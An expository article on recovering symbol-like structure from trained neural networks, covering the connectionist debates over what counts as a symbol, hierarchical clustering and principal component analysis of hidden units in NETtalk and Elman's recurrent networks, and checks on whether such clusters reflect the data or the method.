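# Recovering symbolic content from trained neural networks by clustering, damage and the study of single units

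## What it means to find symbols in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Researchers train it by giving it examples while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Work on such networks began in the 1940s and became prominent again in the 1980s under the name connectionism, when psychologists and philosophers adopted networks as models of the mind. Today's large language models are also neural networks, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

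A conventional program for logic might hold the expression "A and B" in memory, and its programmer can point to the part that stands for A. A trained network holds only numbers, with no record of what they stand for. Since the 1980s researchers have tried to work this out by comparing patterns of activity, damaging parts of the network and examining units one at a time. Training may have produced something like the programmer's symbols, or only a diffuse equivalent of them. The tidy structure an analyst finds may also have been in the training examples all along, or have come from the method of analysis.

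### Units, weights and hidden layers

Each unit has an activation value, often between 0 and 1, and each connection has a weight, which may be positive or negative. The influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is the product of the two:

influence = *a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢᵤ

A unit with several incoming connections adds up their influences, and an activation function turns the sum into the unit's activation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the simplest such function is a step, which turns the unit on if the sum exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. Networks of the 1980s mostly used a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

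Units are usually arranged in layers. The designer decides what the input and output units represent. In a network that classifies animals, for example, one input unit might represent "has hooves" and one output unit "horse". Training, rather than the designer, determines the role of the hidden units between them.

A network for "exclusive or" is small enough to follow by hand. It has two input units, for the statements *p* and *q*, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its single output unit should come on when exactly one of the statements is true. If the inputs connect directly to the output, no choice of weights works. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so its threshold is zero or higher. It must come on for *p* alone and for *q* alone, so each weight exceeds the threshold. But then the sum of the weights also exceeds the threshold, and the output wrongly comes on when both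 statements are true. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this failure famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and funding for network research largely stopped for over a decade.

Two hidden units solve the problem. Each has a weight of 1 from both inputs, and their thresholds are 0.5 and 1.5. The first, OR, comes on when at least one statement is true, and the second, AND, comes on only when both are. OR connects to the output with a weight of 1 and AND with a weight of −1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The network now gives the right answer for all four inputs.

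A different network could also compute exclusive-or, using one hidden unit that comes on for *p* without *q* (weights 1 and −1, threshold 0.5) and one that comes on for *q* without *p*, each with a weight of 1 to the output.

| Input (*p*, *q*) | OR, AND | *p*-only, *q*-only | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
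| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each pair of values in the middle columns is an activation profile, the list of values that the hidden units take for one input. Each profile is a point in activation space, which has one axis for each hidden unit. The two networks give the same output for every input, but their hidden units group the inputs differently. In the OR/AND network, *p* alone and *q* alone share a point. In the other network, they are at different points, and "both true" shares a point with "neither true".

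### Why explanation comes after training

These weights were chosen by hand, which is exactly what nobody does with a network of any size. Training by error correction starts from random weights. For a connection into an output unit, the classic delta rule is

change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × *a*ᵢ

If the output should have been 1 but was 0.4, the error is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the sending unit fully on, the weight goes up by 0.06. The procedure repeats this calculation for every connection and example, many times.

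Hidden units pose a problem for the rule because there is no desired activation to compare them with. Smolensky (1988) remarked in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that they are never "told" what their values should be, even during training. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, handles this by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the output error and adjusting its incoming weights accordingly. It needs a smooth activation function, so a trained version of the little network would have hidden values such as 0.04 or 0.93 where the table has 0 and 1. Depending on the random start, training may arrive at the OR/AND arrangement, the other one, or something harder to name.

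The designer knows the task, the coding of inputs and outputs, the examples and the learning rule, but not what the network's hidden units stand for. With two hidden units, the designer can work this out in a few minutes with a table. With hundreds, the difficulty of doing so was already a serious embarrassment to researchers. *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, by the philosopher István Berkeley, reports several complaints, including Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky's remark that anyone who opens up a network sees "a big pile of goo". Michael McCloskey went further in 1991, arguing that researchers who cannot interpret a trained network in detail should not present it as a theory of human cognition, or even as a demonstration of a theoretical point. Language models now have up to trillions of weights, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues,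 2026) notes that the internal mechanisms behind their behaviour remain poorly understood.

In work from 1989 and 1990, the philosopher Andy Clark saw in this a reversal of the usual order of explanation. Classical cognitive science began with a competence theory, an abstract account of how a class of problems is solved, such as a grammar for a system that handles sentences. The theorist then expected the actual processing to draw on knowledge of that theory, explicit or tacit. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark (1990) argues that connectionists instead start with the network and have to find out afterwards how it works. In a later essay, *Dealing in Futures*, he described the new approach as "representation-generating" where the old one had been representation-assuming. Inner representations now have to be explained, and their contents may be far from any category with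 an everyday name.

Clark's 1990 article also distinguishes two ways a classical rule might relate to a network. On the view Clark attributes to Smolensky, the rule describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, much as Newton's laws describe an idealised part of physics, and nothing in the network embodies the rule. On what Clark calls a "rogue" account, one part or aspect of the network does embody it. Behaviour alone will often fit both accounts, which is a good reason to examine the network's internals.

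### One unit, many units and the subsymbol

What to look for in a trained network depends on how it might represent things. In a local representation, one unit or one state stands for one thing. The stock example is the "grandmother neuron", a cell that fires only when a person thinks of their grandmother. In a distributed representation, many units together represent each thing, and each unit helps represent many things.

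The toy network shows both. In the *p*-only/*q*-only arrangement, a single unit represents "*p* without *q*". In the OR/AND arrangement, no single unit represents "exactly one is true". The network represents it by having OR on and AND off, since OR is also on when both are true. Coarse coding extends this idea. Each unit responds to a broad set of things, and the overlap of several sets picks one out, just as three people who each know only roughly where a sound came from can locate it by combining their estimates.

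Distributed codes have practical advantages. Ten on/off units can label only ten items if each item has its own unit, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. Similar items can have similar patterns. When many units contribute to each response, losing a few tends to make the responses slightly less accurate without destroying them. Training also tends to produce distributed codes even when the designer hasn't specified them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text and distinguished vowels from consonants by patterns across all its hidden units.

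Smolensky called the activity of one such unit a subsymbol, and defined subsymbols by both their meaning and how they are processed. A connectionist model typically uses many subsymbols to represent what a traditional model represents with one symbol, and each subsymbol corresponds to some finer feature. Subsymbols take part in numerical computation, so what a conventional program does in one discrete step, such as fetching an item from memory, may be the combined result of many small numerical steps. To compare the two kinds of model, Smolensky proposed to "amalgamate, so to speak, the subsymbols into symbols", which is a fair description of what clustering methods attempt. This leaves open whether the resulting symbols play a part in the network's own processing or exist only in the researcher's description of it.

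### Rival definitions of a symbol

Researchers can agree on every number in a network and still disagree about whether it contains symbols, because they mean different things by "symbol". Much of the argument goes back to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976. Under this hypothesis, the capacity to store and manipulate symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

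Vera and Simon (1993) give the broadest definition in *Situated Action*, where they defend the hypothesis against researchers who thought that people mostly respond to their surroundings directly, without inner symbols. They define a symbol as a pattern that designates or denotes, meaning that the system can use it to get access to something else, such as an animal, a movement or another symbol. The system must be able to tell whether two patterns are the same and behave differently depending on the result. Symbols can take any physical form, and they can combine into larger structures but need not. This definition let Vera and Simon count even ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle from camera images, as a symbol system.

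Dean Pomerleau, who had built ALVINN, and David Touretzky objected to this. In *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994) replied that Vera and Simon had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis. They accepted that symbols must denote and added combinatorial power as a condition. They worried that the broad reading makes the hypothesis trivial. If every signal is a symbol, then symbol systems obviously suffice for intelligence, because they can compute anything computable, and the hypothesis no longer distinguishes one kind of machine from another.

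*The Hearts of Symbols* (Touretzky, 1993) illustrates the extra condition with a model that Terry Regier had trained to detect spatial relations such as "above" and "into" in simple cartoon scenes. An output unit came on when the relation held. Touretzky regarded the model as a trainable detector, crude next to the computer vision systems of the time, and denied that it contained any symbol, because nothing in it composed "above" with anything else. For Touretzky, however, a "symbol" in a network trained by backpropagation is a cluster of points in a continuous space, and the same word may occupy different points in different contexts, so a symbol need not look like a mark on a tape.

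Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the oldest and strictest of the three accounts in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that a mind needs representations with constituents, and processes sensitive to how those constituents are combined. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A", and the same operation works for every conjunction, however complicated its parts. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" connected to another node labelled "A". Activity in the first node causes activity in the second, which gives the correct inference, but no part of the first node means A. Only its label has parts, and the label belongs to the diagram, so changing it would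 not affect how the machine runs.

That last observation should concern anyone who interprets networks, since the names OR and AND above are labels in this sense. Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that a distributed representation does not have constituents just because it is made up of units. Its parts must themselves mean something and contribute that meaning to the whole. Splitting a concept into finer features does not meet this condition either, and they read Smolensky's subsymbols as representations that are only finer-grained. They accepted that a network might implement a classical symbol system, but said that the psychological explanation would then lie in the symbols and the network would be the hardware.

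Whether an experiment finds symbols can depend on the definition of a symbol. Berkeley, discussing a network trained on logic problems, concluded that the activation values of single hidden units met Vera and Simon's condition for symbols but not Touretzky and Pomerleau's.

### Four tests

Most of the disagreement is about which of four properties something must have to count as a symbol. An experimenter can test for each property separately without settling that question. A network's internal state may have any one of them without the other three.

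Does the state stand for something? At a minimum it must carry information about the thing. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, builds into an account of what representation requires:

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, the average surprise in learning its value, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows *Y*. The quantity is above zero whenever *X* and *Y* are statistically dependent, even if neither represents the other. Suppose the four inputs to the toy network are equally likely. The OR unit then carries 0.81 bits about whether at least one statement is true, which is all there is to know about that. It also carries 0.31 bits about *p* on its own, though nobody would say that it stands for *p*. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation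 Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without having any state that functions as a representation of it. Finding a correlation between a unit and a category is therefore only the first step in showing that the unit represents the category.

Vera and Simon's same-or-different comparison presupposes that the state is discrete. A trained network's activation values vary continuously, so its states count as discrete only if the activation profiles fall into groups with gaps between them, and small differences within a group have little or no effect on what the network does. If the hidden values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a researcher can still cut the range at 0.5 and name the halves, but the researcher has imposed that division. A quantity that varies smoothly, like the height of a thermometer column, fails this test but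 may still represent something well.

Showing that a network uses an internal state requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the state and observing the output. When *p* is true and *q* is false, the output of the OR/AND network is on. Forcing the AND unit on without changing the inputs turns the output off, as if both statements were true. The change in behaviour therefore fits the content attributed to the unit. This fit matters because breaking a component almost always changes something. Yetman illustrates the requirement with a street map. If its owner can use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it is useful, but not as a representation of streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to find their way.

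Yetman's conditions for representation, which are meant to be jointly sufficient, require roughly that an internal state stand for something and that the network use it. They do not include discreteness or recombination. A network can therefore have inner representations by a fairly demanding standard without having symbols.

One test is whether the state can be recombined with others. The classic example is that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". For a network to do this with symbols, a state for dogs would have to occur when it processes either sentence and make the same contribution whether the dogs are chasing or being chased, including in pairings absent from training. The toy network barely allows this test, because it combines OR and AND into "exactly one" in only a single arrangement, fixed by the weights. Researchers also disagree about what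 counts as combination. Fodor and Pylyshyn required a combined representation to contain its parts literally, whereas *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) attributes a limited kind of composition to ordinary networks, through vectors within a layer and connections between layers, and additional kinds to transformers, the design behind language models.

Modern systems have disturbed the old debate most on the question of recombination. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that language models can combine ideas unlikely to have appeared together in their training text, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They still find a gap between networks and people, but judge it smaller than ever before. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks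 still lack human-like systematic compositionality. The evidence on both sides is mostly about outputs, and a system may combine words competently without containing states that can be recombined. Griffiths and colleagues also note that people produced the training data using symbolic systems such as grammar, logic and programming languages, so symbol-like behaviour may reflect the structure of the problem while the mechanism inside the network remains subsymbolic. Settling the question requires finding the states and testing them, as McCoy and colleagues set out to do with Smolensky's tensor products, which bind each element of a structure to its role.

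### Three families of method

Researchers look for the states in three main ways. In clustering, they record an activation profile for each input, without changing the network, and group the profiles that lie close together. Thornton (1994) recalls in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* that in the early 1990s this looked like a promising way to connect the symbolic and connectionist levels of description. Clustering can provide evidence about whether states stand for something and, if the groups are well separated, whether they are discrete, but it cannot show that the network uses the groups. In a lesion study, or ablation, researchers remove or corrupt units, connections or directions in a trained network and record which abilities suffer. This gives evidence that the network uses the damaged part, though a part may matter to a task without representing anything the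 task is about. In the third approach, researchers record from one unit at a time, much as a neuroscientist records from a single cell, to find which inputs produce which levels of activity. In large models, they more often study a feature direction, a line through activation space along which activity tracks one interpretable property. Like clustering, recording from a unit or direction is observation, but a researcher who has found what looks like a content there can also set it to a new value and see whether the output changes to match.

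## Clustering the activity of hidden units

*Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) used statistical tools to analyze a network too large to work out by hand in a table. The main tool was hierarchical clustering, which gathers nearby activation profiles into groups, and those groups into larger groups.

### Building a cluster tree

The researcher first switches learning off, then runs a set of inputs through the network and records the hidden units' activations for each one. This usually gives thousands of activation profiles, too many to draw, so the researcher averages them by category. For a network that pronounces text, one category might be all the profiles recorded when the correct answer was the sound "t". If the network has 80 hidden units, each category then has a single profile of 80 numbers.

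The researcher then has to decide what "close" means. One option is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points *x* and *y* in activation space:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = √ Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²

Another is correlation distance, 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two profiles across the hidden units:

*r* = Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *x̄*)(*y*ₖ − *ȳ*) / √[Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *x̄*)² · Σₖ (*y*ₖ − *ȳ*)²]

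Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are the average activations in each profile. Correlation distance is 0 when two profiles rise and fall together perfectly and 2 when they are exact opposites. It does not depend on the overall level of activity. If every value in a profile halves, the correlation distance between the old and new profiles is 0, but the Euclidean distance is not.

The merging itself is simple. Gagolewski, Cena and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Clustering with OWA-based Linkages, the Lance–Williams Formula, and Dendrogram Inversions*, set out the standard procedure: start with every item in a cluster of its own, merge the two closest clusters, and repeat until only one remains. After the first merge, this requires a distance between groups as well as between points. The rule that supplies it is called the linkage, and there are three common ones:

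- single linkage: *D*(*A*, *B*) = the smallest *d*(*a*, *b*)
- complete linkage: *D*(*A*, *B*) = the largest *d*(*a*, *b*)
- average linkage: *D*(*A*, *B*) = (1 / |*A*||*B*|) Σ *d*(*a*, *b*)

In each case *a* ranges over the members of *A* and *b* over the members of *B*, and |*A*| is the number of members of *A*. The result is a tree, or dendrogram, whose leaves are the original items. Two branches join at a height equal to the distance at which their clusters merged. A horizontal cut through the tree at a given height gives the clusters that exist at that distance.

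Suppose a network with three hidden units has the following average profiles for two vowels, *i* (as in "Pete") and *u* (as in "lute"), and two consonants, *t* and *d*.

| Sound | Profile | Distance to *u* | Distance to *t* | Distance to *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i* | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| *u* | (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) | | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| *t* | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | | | 0.17 |
| *d* | (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | | | |

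The distances are Euclidean. The closest pair is *t* and *d*, which merge at 0.17. With average linkage, *i* and *u* are 1.06 and 1.05 from the new cluster but only 0.41 from each other, so they merge next. The two pairs then join at 1.06, the average of the four distances between a vowel and a consonant. Cutting the tree anywhere between 0.41 and 1.06 separates the vowels from the consonants.

Other choices of linkage or distance change the merge heights in this example but not the tree. The last merge would come at 0.99 with single linkage and 1.14 with complete linkage. With correlation distance and average linkage, the three merges come at 0.03, 0.20 and 1.83. In larger sets of profiles, these choices are more likely to change the tree. Single linkage can join two distant groups through a chain of items between them, whereas complete linkage tends to produce compact clusters.

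Ties between distances can also affect the clustering. In the OR/AND network for exclusive-or, "*p* alone" and "*q* alone" share the point (1, 0), so they merge at a distance of 0. The points for "neither" and "both", (0, 0) and (1, 1), are then each at a distance of 1 from that pair, and the activations don't determine which should join it first. For this reason, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) treats a fixed convention for breaking ties as part of the linkage rule.

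Older papers may use different names for clustering methods. Rosenberg used a method called "centroid" clustering but defined it as the average of the distances between all pairs of members, which is now called average linkage. Centroid linkage now means the distance between the two groups' mean points. It can produce trees in which a later merge sits lower than an earlier one. For example, if three points are almost exactly 1 apart from one another, two of them merge at about 1, and the third then joins at about 0.87, its distance from their midpoint. According to *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023), centroid linkage is closely tied to Euclidean distance, while single, complete and average linkage work with any distance, including 1 − *r*.

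### NETtalk

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk to convert English text into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech, which a synthesiser could play aloud. English spelling makes this difficult. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave", for example, but not in "have". Commercial systems of the time combined pronunciation rules with a large table of common and irregular words. NETtalk started with neither and learned from examples by backpropagation.

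Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network to produce the sound of the middle letter in a window of seven, using the three letters on either side as context. The text then moved along by one letter. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The network had 18,629 weights, counting the thresholds. Twenty-one of the output units stood for features of articulation, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or how high the tongue is, and five stood for stress and syllable boundaries. Each phoneme had its own code across these units, and the network's answer was the phoneme whose code made the smallest angle with the actual output.

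A version with 120 hidden units learned the 1,000 most common English words to 98% of phonemes correct. It scored 77% without further training on a dictionary of 20,012 words, most of which were not in its training set. From the amount of random noise the weights could tolerate, Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the 80-unit network held about 80,000 bits of information. The dictionary contained nearly 2,000,000 bits, too many to store in the weights. The network therefore had to be using regularities in English pronunciation, and they wanted to know which ones.

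About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. So the two researchers looked at the pattern of activity across all the hidden units. They sorted the inputs by letter-to-sound pair, so that "c" as in "cat" and "c" as in "city" were separate categories. Averaging the activity within each category gave 79 profiles of 80 values each, which they clustered using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

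The tree split first into vowels and consonants, with no exceptions. Below that, the vowels grouped mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Networks trained from different random starting weights produced much the same tree. The same division appeared in NETtalk's speech early in training, when it produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling.

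However, the hidden units may have grouped similar sounds together simply because of how Sejnowski and Rosenberg coded the outputs. They used features of articulation, so similar sounds had similar target patterns from the start. Rosenberg's own study avoided this problem by giving the network 55 output units, one for each phoneme or special symbol, so the target for "t" was no more like the target for "d" than like the target for a vowel.

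Rosenberg's network again had 80 hidden units. After ten passes through a large selection of dictionary words (the paper gives both 11,000 and 16,000 as the number), it produced 92% of the phonemes correctly in its training words and 90% in 1,000 new words. Rosenberg recorded the hidden units' activations for the new words and averaged them for each of 48 phonemes, leaving out cases the network got wrong, though including them made little difference. Rosenberg then clustered the averages using 1 − *r* as the distance and average linkage. Complete linkage gave similar results.

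Vowels and consonants again formed the two main branches, with two exceptions on the consonant side. Although nobody had given the network any information about tongues, the vowel branch then divided by where in the mouth the tongue makes the sound. Front vowels, such as those in "Pete", "bit" and "bat", separated from back vowels, such as those in "lute", "book" and "father". The front vowels divided next by tongue height, with the high vowels of "Pete" and "bit" apart from the lower vowels of "bake" and "bat", and the vowel of "bet" in between. The back vowels also divided by height.

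The consonants clustered differently, forming between five and ten groups mostly according to the letter that usually spells them. One group contained the first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", all of which can correspond to the letter "t". The sounds "p" and "f" were together, presumably because of words like "phone", and so were the hard and soft sounds of "g".

This is nearly the reverse of the earlier tree, in which vowels grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. The two studies used different output codes, training words, distances and linkages, so no single change explains the reversal. The choice of categories probably contributed. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged hidden-unit activity separately for each letter that could spell a sound, which kept the effect of the letter visible among the vowels, whereas Rosenberg averaged over all the spellings of a sound.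 The researcher chooses these categories before clustering, and the choice limits which groupings the tree can show.

One of Rosenberg's two further checks on the vowel result was factor analysis, which describes many correlated variables by a few underlying factors, each a weighted combination of the originals. For ten simple vowels, three factors accounted for 68% of the variance and corresponded roughly to low, back and front tongue positions. The short, unstressed vowel of "about" was an anomaly because it scored high on "front". Rosenberg then used the three factors to predict textbook values for the place and height of each vowel, and the correlation between predicted and textbook values was 0.96 for both. With only ten vowels, some of this fit would be expected by chance. Three columns of random numbers would explain a third of the variance in the textbook values on average, but the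 factors explained over nine-tenths of it.

Rosenberg also checked the clusters against the network's behaviour. If the hidden units treat two sounds as similar, the network should sometimes mistake one for the other. Rosenberg tabulated how often the network gave each phoneme in place of every other phoneme, and ran the same analyses on the table. The network confused vowels mostly with vowels and consonants with consonants, and the vowel confusions formed clusters that were roughly front, back and not high. The correlations with textbook place and height fell to 0.87 and 0.85, and neither fit was statistically significant. The network made few errors, especially among the consonants, where it consistently confused only four pairs. The agreement makes it more plausible that the clusters matter to the network's output, but Rosenberg did not change any hidden activations to test this. Rosenberg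 also found that much of the vowel map was already present in the dictionary's spelling statistics.

### Elman's word-prediction network

NETtalk's outputs were labelled with the sounds that Rosenberg later found in its clusters. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) applied the same method to a network that was trained without any categories to predict the next word in a stream of text.

A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs by filling in templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food. Elman then joined the sentences into an unbroken stream of 27,354 words, part of which read "woman smash plate cat move man". Each word had its own input unit, so the code for "cat" was no more like the code for "dog" than like the code for "smash". Any similarity between words in the hidden layer therefore had to come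 from the order of words in the stream.

The network had 150 hidden units and 150 context units. After each word, the context units copied the hidden units' activations and fed them back to the hidden units along with the next word. In this design, called a simple recurrent network, the hidden activations depend on both the current word and the words before it.

Nobody could predict the exact next word in such a stream, so the best strategy is to give each candidate a value proportional to its probability. After six passes through the text, the network came close to this, with an average cosine of 0.916 between its outputs and the true probabilities. A cosine of 1 would mean the two were exactly proportional.

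Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through the network again and averaged the hidden activations for each of the 29 words. Clustering these averages produced a tree with two main branches, one for verbs and one for nouns. The verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that sometimes do and those that never do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones into groups that included food and breakable things. "Lion", "dragon" and "monster", which eat people and smash plates in these sentences, formed a small separate branch.

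Elman supplied the names of these categories. The network had access only to the text, and Elman reported Jay McClelland's comparison of the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. The network had learned which words are used in similar ways in sentences. In a corpus built from templates, this corresponds closely to what the words mean.

The hidden activations also depend on context, so they vary between uses of the same word. Elman found that no two occurrences of "boy" produced identical activations. With some exceptions, occurrences at the start of a sentence clustered together and those at the end formed another group, arranged by the preceding words. The occurrences of "girl" followed the same pattern. Elman argued that such a network can thereby represent both a word in general and each particular use of it, without the separate labels that a conventional program would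 attach to each instance.

A word's profile appears to vary regularly with context. Position in the sentence, for example, seems to shift "boy" and "girl" in the same way. If so, the network might still be able to treat a word and its position as separate parts that can be recombined. The tree shows similar arrangements for the two words, but not whether later processing uses them.

With the weights still frozen, Elman also replaced "man" throughout a new set of 10,000 sentences with "zog", an invented word whose code had not appeared in training. In the resulting tree, "zog" took the place that "man" had occupied among the human nouns. Elman compared this to the way a person can guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the sentence around it.

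The result also shows how much a word's average profile depends on its context. The network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so the word's position in the tree must have come largely from the words that preceded it. Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out that words of the same category tend to follow the same kinds of word, so their average profiles will be similar for that reason alone, possibly even in a network that has learned nothing. To address this concern about averaging, Elman also clustered all the individual profiles. The overall tree was the same, and no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch.

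### What averaging discards

An average profile may describe a state that the network is never in. For example, an exclusive-or network may have one hidden unit for *p* without *q* and another for *q* without *p*. When exactly one statement is true, the network's profile is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The average for this category is (0.5, 0.5), which no input produces. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that both units come on halfway, and would miss the two separate states.

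The test of discreteness looks for gaps between groups of individual profiles. If the researcher averages each category's profiles into a single point, there will be space between the points whether or not the original profiles overlapped. The average also doesn't show how widely a category's members are spread, and it can obscure a few exceptional members.

John Bullinaria ran into several of these problems with a descendant of NETtalk. The network had 300 hidden units and a window of 13 letters, and it learned to pronounce all 2,998 words in its training set correctly, including the irregular ones. His chapter *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* begins by reducing the 12,744 individual profiles to 65 averages, one for each main letter-to-sound pair. The tree of averages looked sensible, with vowels, consonants and silent letters mostly in separate groups,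 although "k" pronounced as "k" was grouped with the silent letters.

The clusters were less tidy for individual words. When Bullinaria clustered 72 occurrences of the letter "i", the long sound in "mine" was clearly separated from the short sound in "pick", but some words were on the wrong side. "Give", which has the short sound, was next to "gibe" on the long side. "Pint", which has the long sound, was next to "tint" on the short side, as were "find", "kind", "mind" and other long-sound words of that pattern. For the letter "o", the average profiles were closer to one another than to the words they were supposed to summarise.

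The network pronounced all of these words correctly, so it could evidently tell "give" from "gibe" even though their profiles were close together. The clustering had captured the general spelling rule but missed the exceptions, which the network had also learned. Bullinaria points out that the network does not use Euclidean distance. Its output weights pick out particular directions in activation space, so a small difference in one of those directions can change the answer while a large difference elsewhere changes nothing. The distances between the 65 averages were also too similar to support much clustering, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

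### Principal components

Whatever the linkage, a tree places every item in a branch, so a property that varies smoothly, such as tongue height, appears as a series of splits. The tree also records how far apart two profiles are but not the direction in which they differ, so it doesn't show when two pairs of profiles differ in exactly the same way.

Principal component analysis keeps this information. It finds the direction in activation space along which the profiles vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the profiles' covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The researcher can then plot each profile by its position on a few components instead of its activation in every hidden unit.

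For the four sounds in the worked example, the first component accounts for 92% of the variance. It separates vowels from consonants along a scale, with *i* at 0.53, *u* at 0.51, *d* at −0.46 and *t* at −0.58. The second component accounts for nearly all the remaining variance and separates *u* from *i*.

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used this method because cluster trees show little about how a network moves from one state to the next. The new network had 70 hidden units and predicted words in longer sentences, many with clauses inside other clauses. In "boy who boys chase chases boy", for example, the verb "chases" has to agree with the first "boy", so the network must keep track of that singular noun while it processes the plural "boys" in between.

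Elman compared the paths of the hidden activations through "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along the second principal component, the paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the embedded clause, and rejoined after the main verb, so they differed for just as long as the network needed to retain whether the subject was singular or plural. The first and third components together distinguished subjects from objects and separated verbs by whether they need an object. On the first and eleventh components, an embedded clause followed roughly the same path as a main clause but was shifted, and each further level of embedding shifted it again. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels.

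A tree that groups the states by similarity might put the two "chase" verbs near each other, but it would not show a difference that begins at one word and ends at another. The network appears to handle an embedded clause with a shifted version of the pattern it uses for a main clause, so the shifted paths are closer to a reusable structure than anything in the 1990 trees.

Principal component analysis has its own weaknesses. Elman looked through the components for ones that showed something interpretable, so a pattern could have appeared by chance. The usefulness of the eleventh component also shows that a direction can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the variance. Principal components are straight lines, whereas a network may arrange a property along a curve. In some networks, no small set of components is enough. In Bullinaria's reading network, the first three accounted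 for only 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, and "give" and the words like "find" were still in the wrong groups when plotted on the first two.

Bullinaria (1994), in *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud*, concluded that neither clustering nor principal components could be relied on for that network, and proposed using the directions that the network itself had learned. For each phoneme *p*, the position of a profile is

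Σₕ *w*ₕₚ *a*ₕ − *θ*ₚ

where *a*ₕ is the activation of hidden unit *h*, *w*ₕₚ is its weight to the output unit for *p*, and *θ*ₚ is that unit's threshold. This is the total input to the output unit, so a profile's position is bound to agree with the network's answer, and "give" falls on the same side as the other short-"i" words. The price is that the researcher can see only the categories already assigned to the output units. The approach would have separated NETtalk's phonemes, but it could not have revealed on its own that the vowels were arranged by tongue position.

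## Whether clusters come from the network, its data or the method

A clean split between vowels and consonants may be something the network learned, but it could also come from regularities in the training examples, from an algorithm that draws a tree for any set of numbers, or from the wiring of the layers before training. Researchers can check by repeating the analysis on the training examples without the network, on data that have no clusters, or on an untrained network.

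### What spelling alone contains

The designers of the original NETtalk had built part of the clustering result into its target codes. In *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure regrouped these codes and found that their articulatory features already separated vowels from consonants almost completely. Only eight of the 24 features appeared in both groups, and one of those eight, "voiced", was in the codes of 21 consonants and only one vowel. Verschure argued that networks with different starting weights produced the same cluster tree because they all had the same targets.

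Rosenberg's own network had no such hint in its targets, but much of the structure was already present in English spelling. Rosenberg searched the 20,000-word dictionary and counted how often each of the ten simple vowels was spelled with each letter. Four of the ten rows show the pattern, in percentages:

| Vowel | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bit" (front) | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
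| "Pete" (front) | 0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |
| "book" (back) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| "lute" (back) | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0 |

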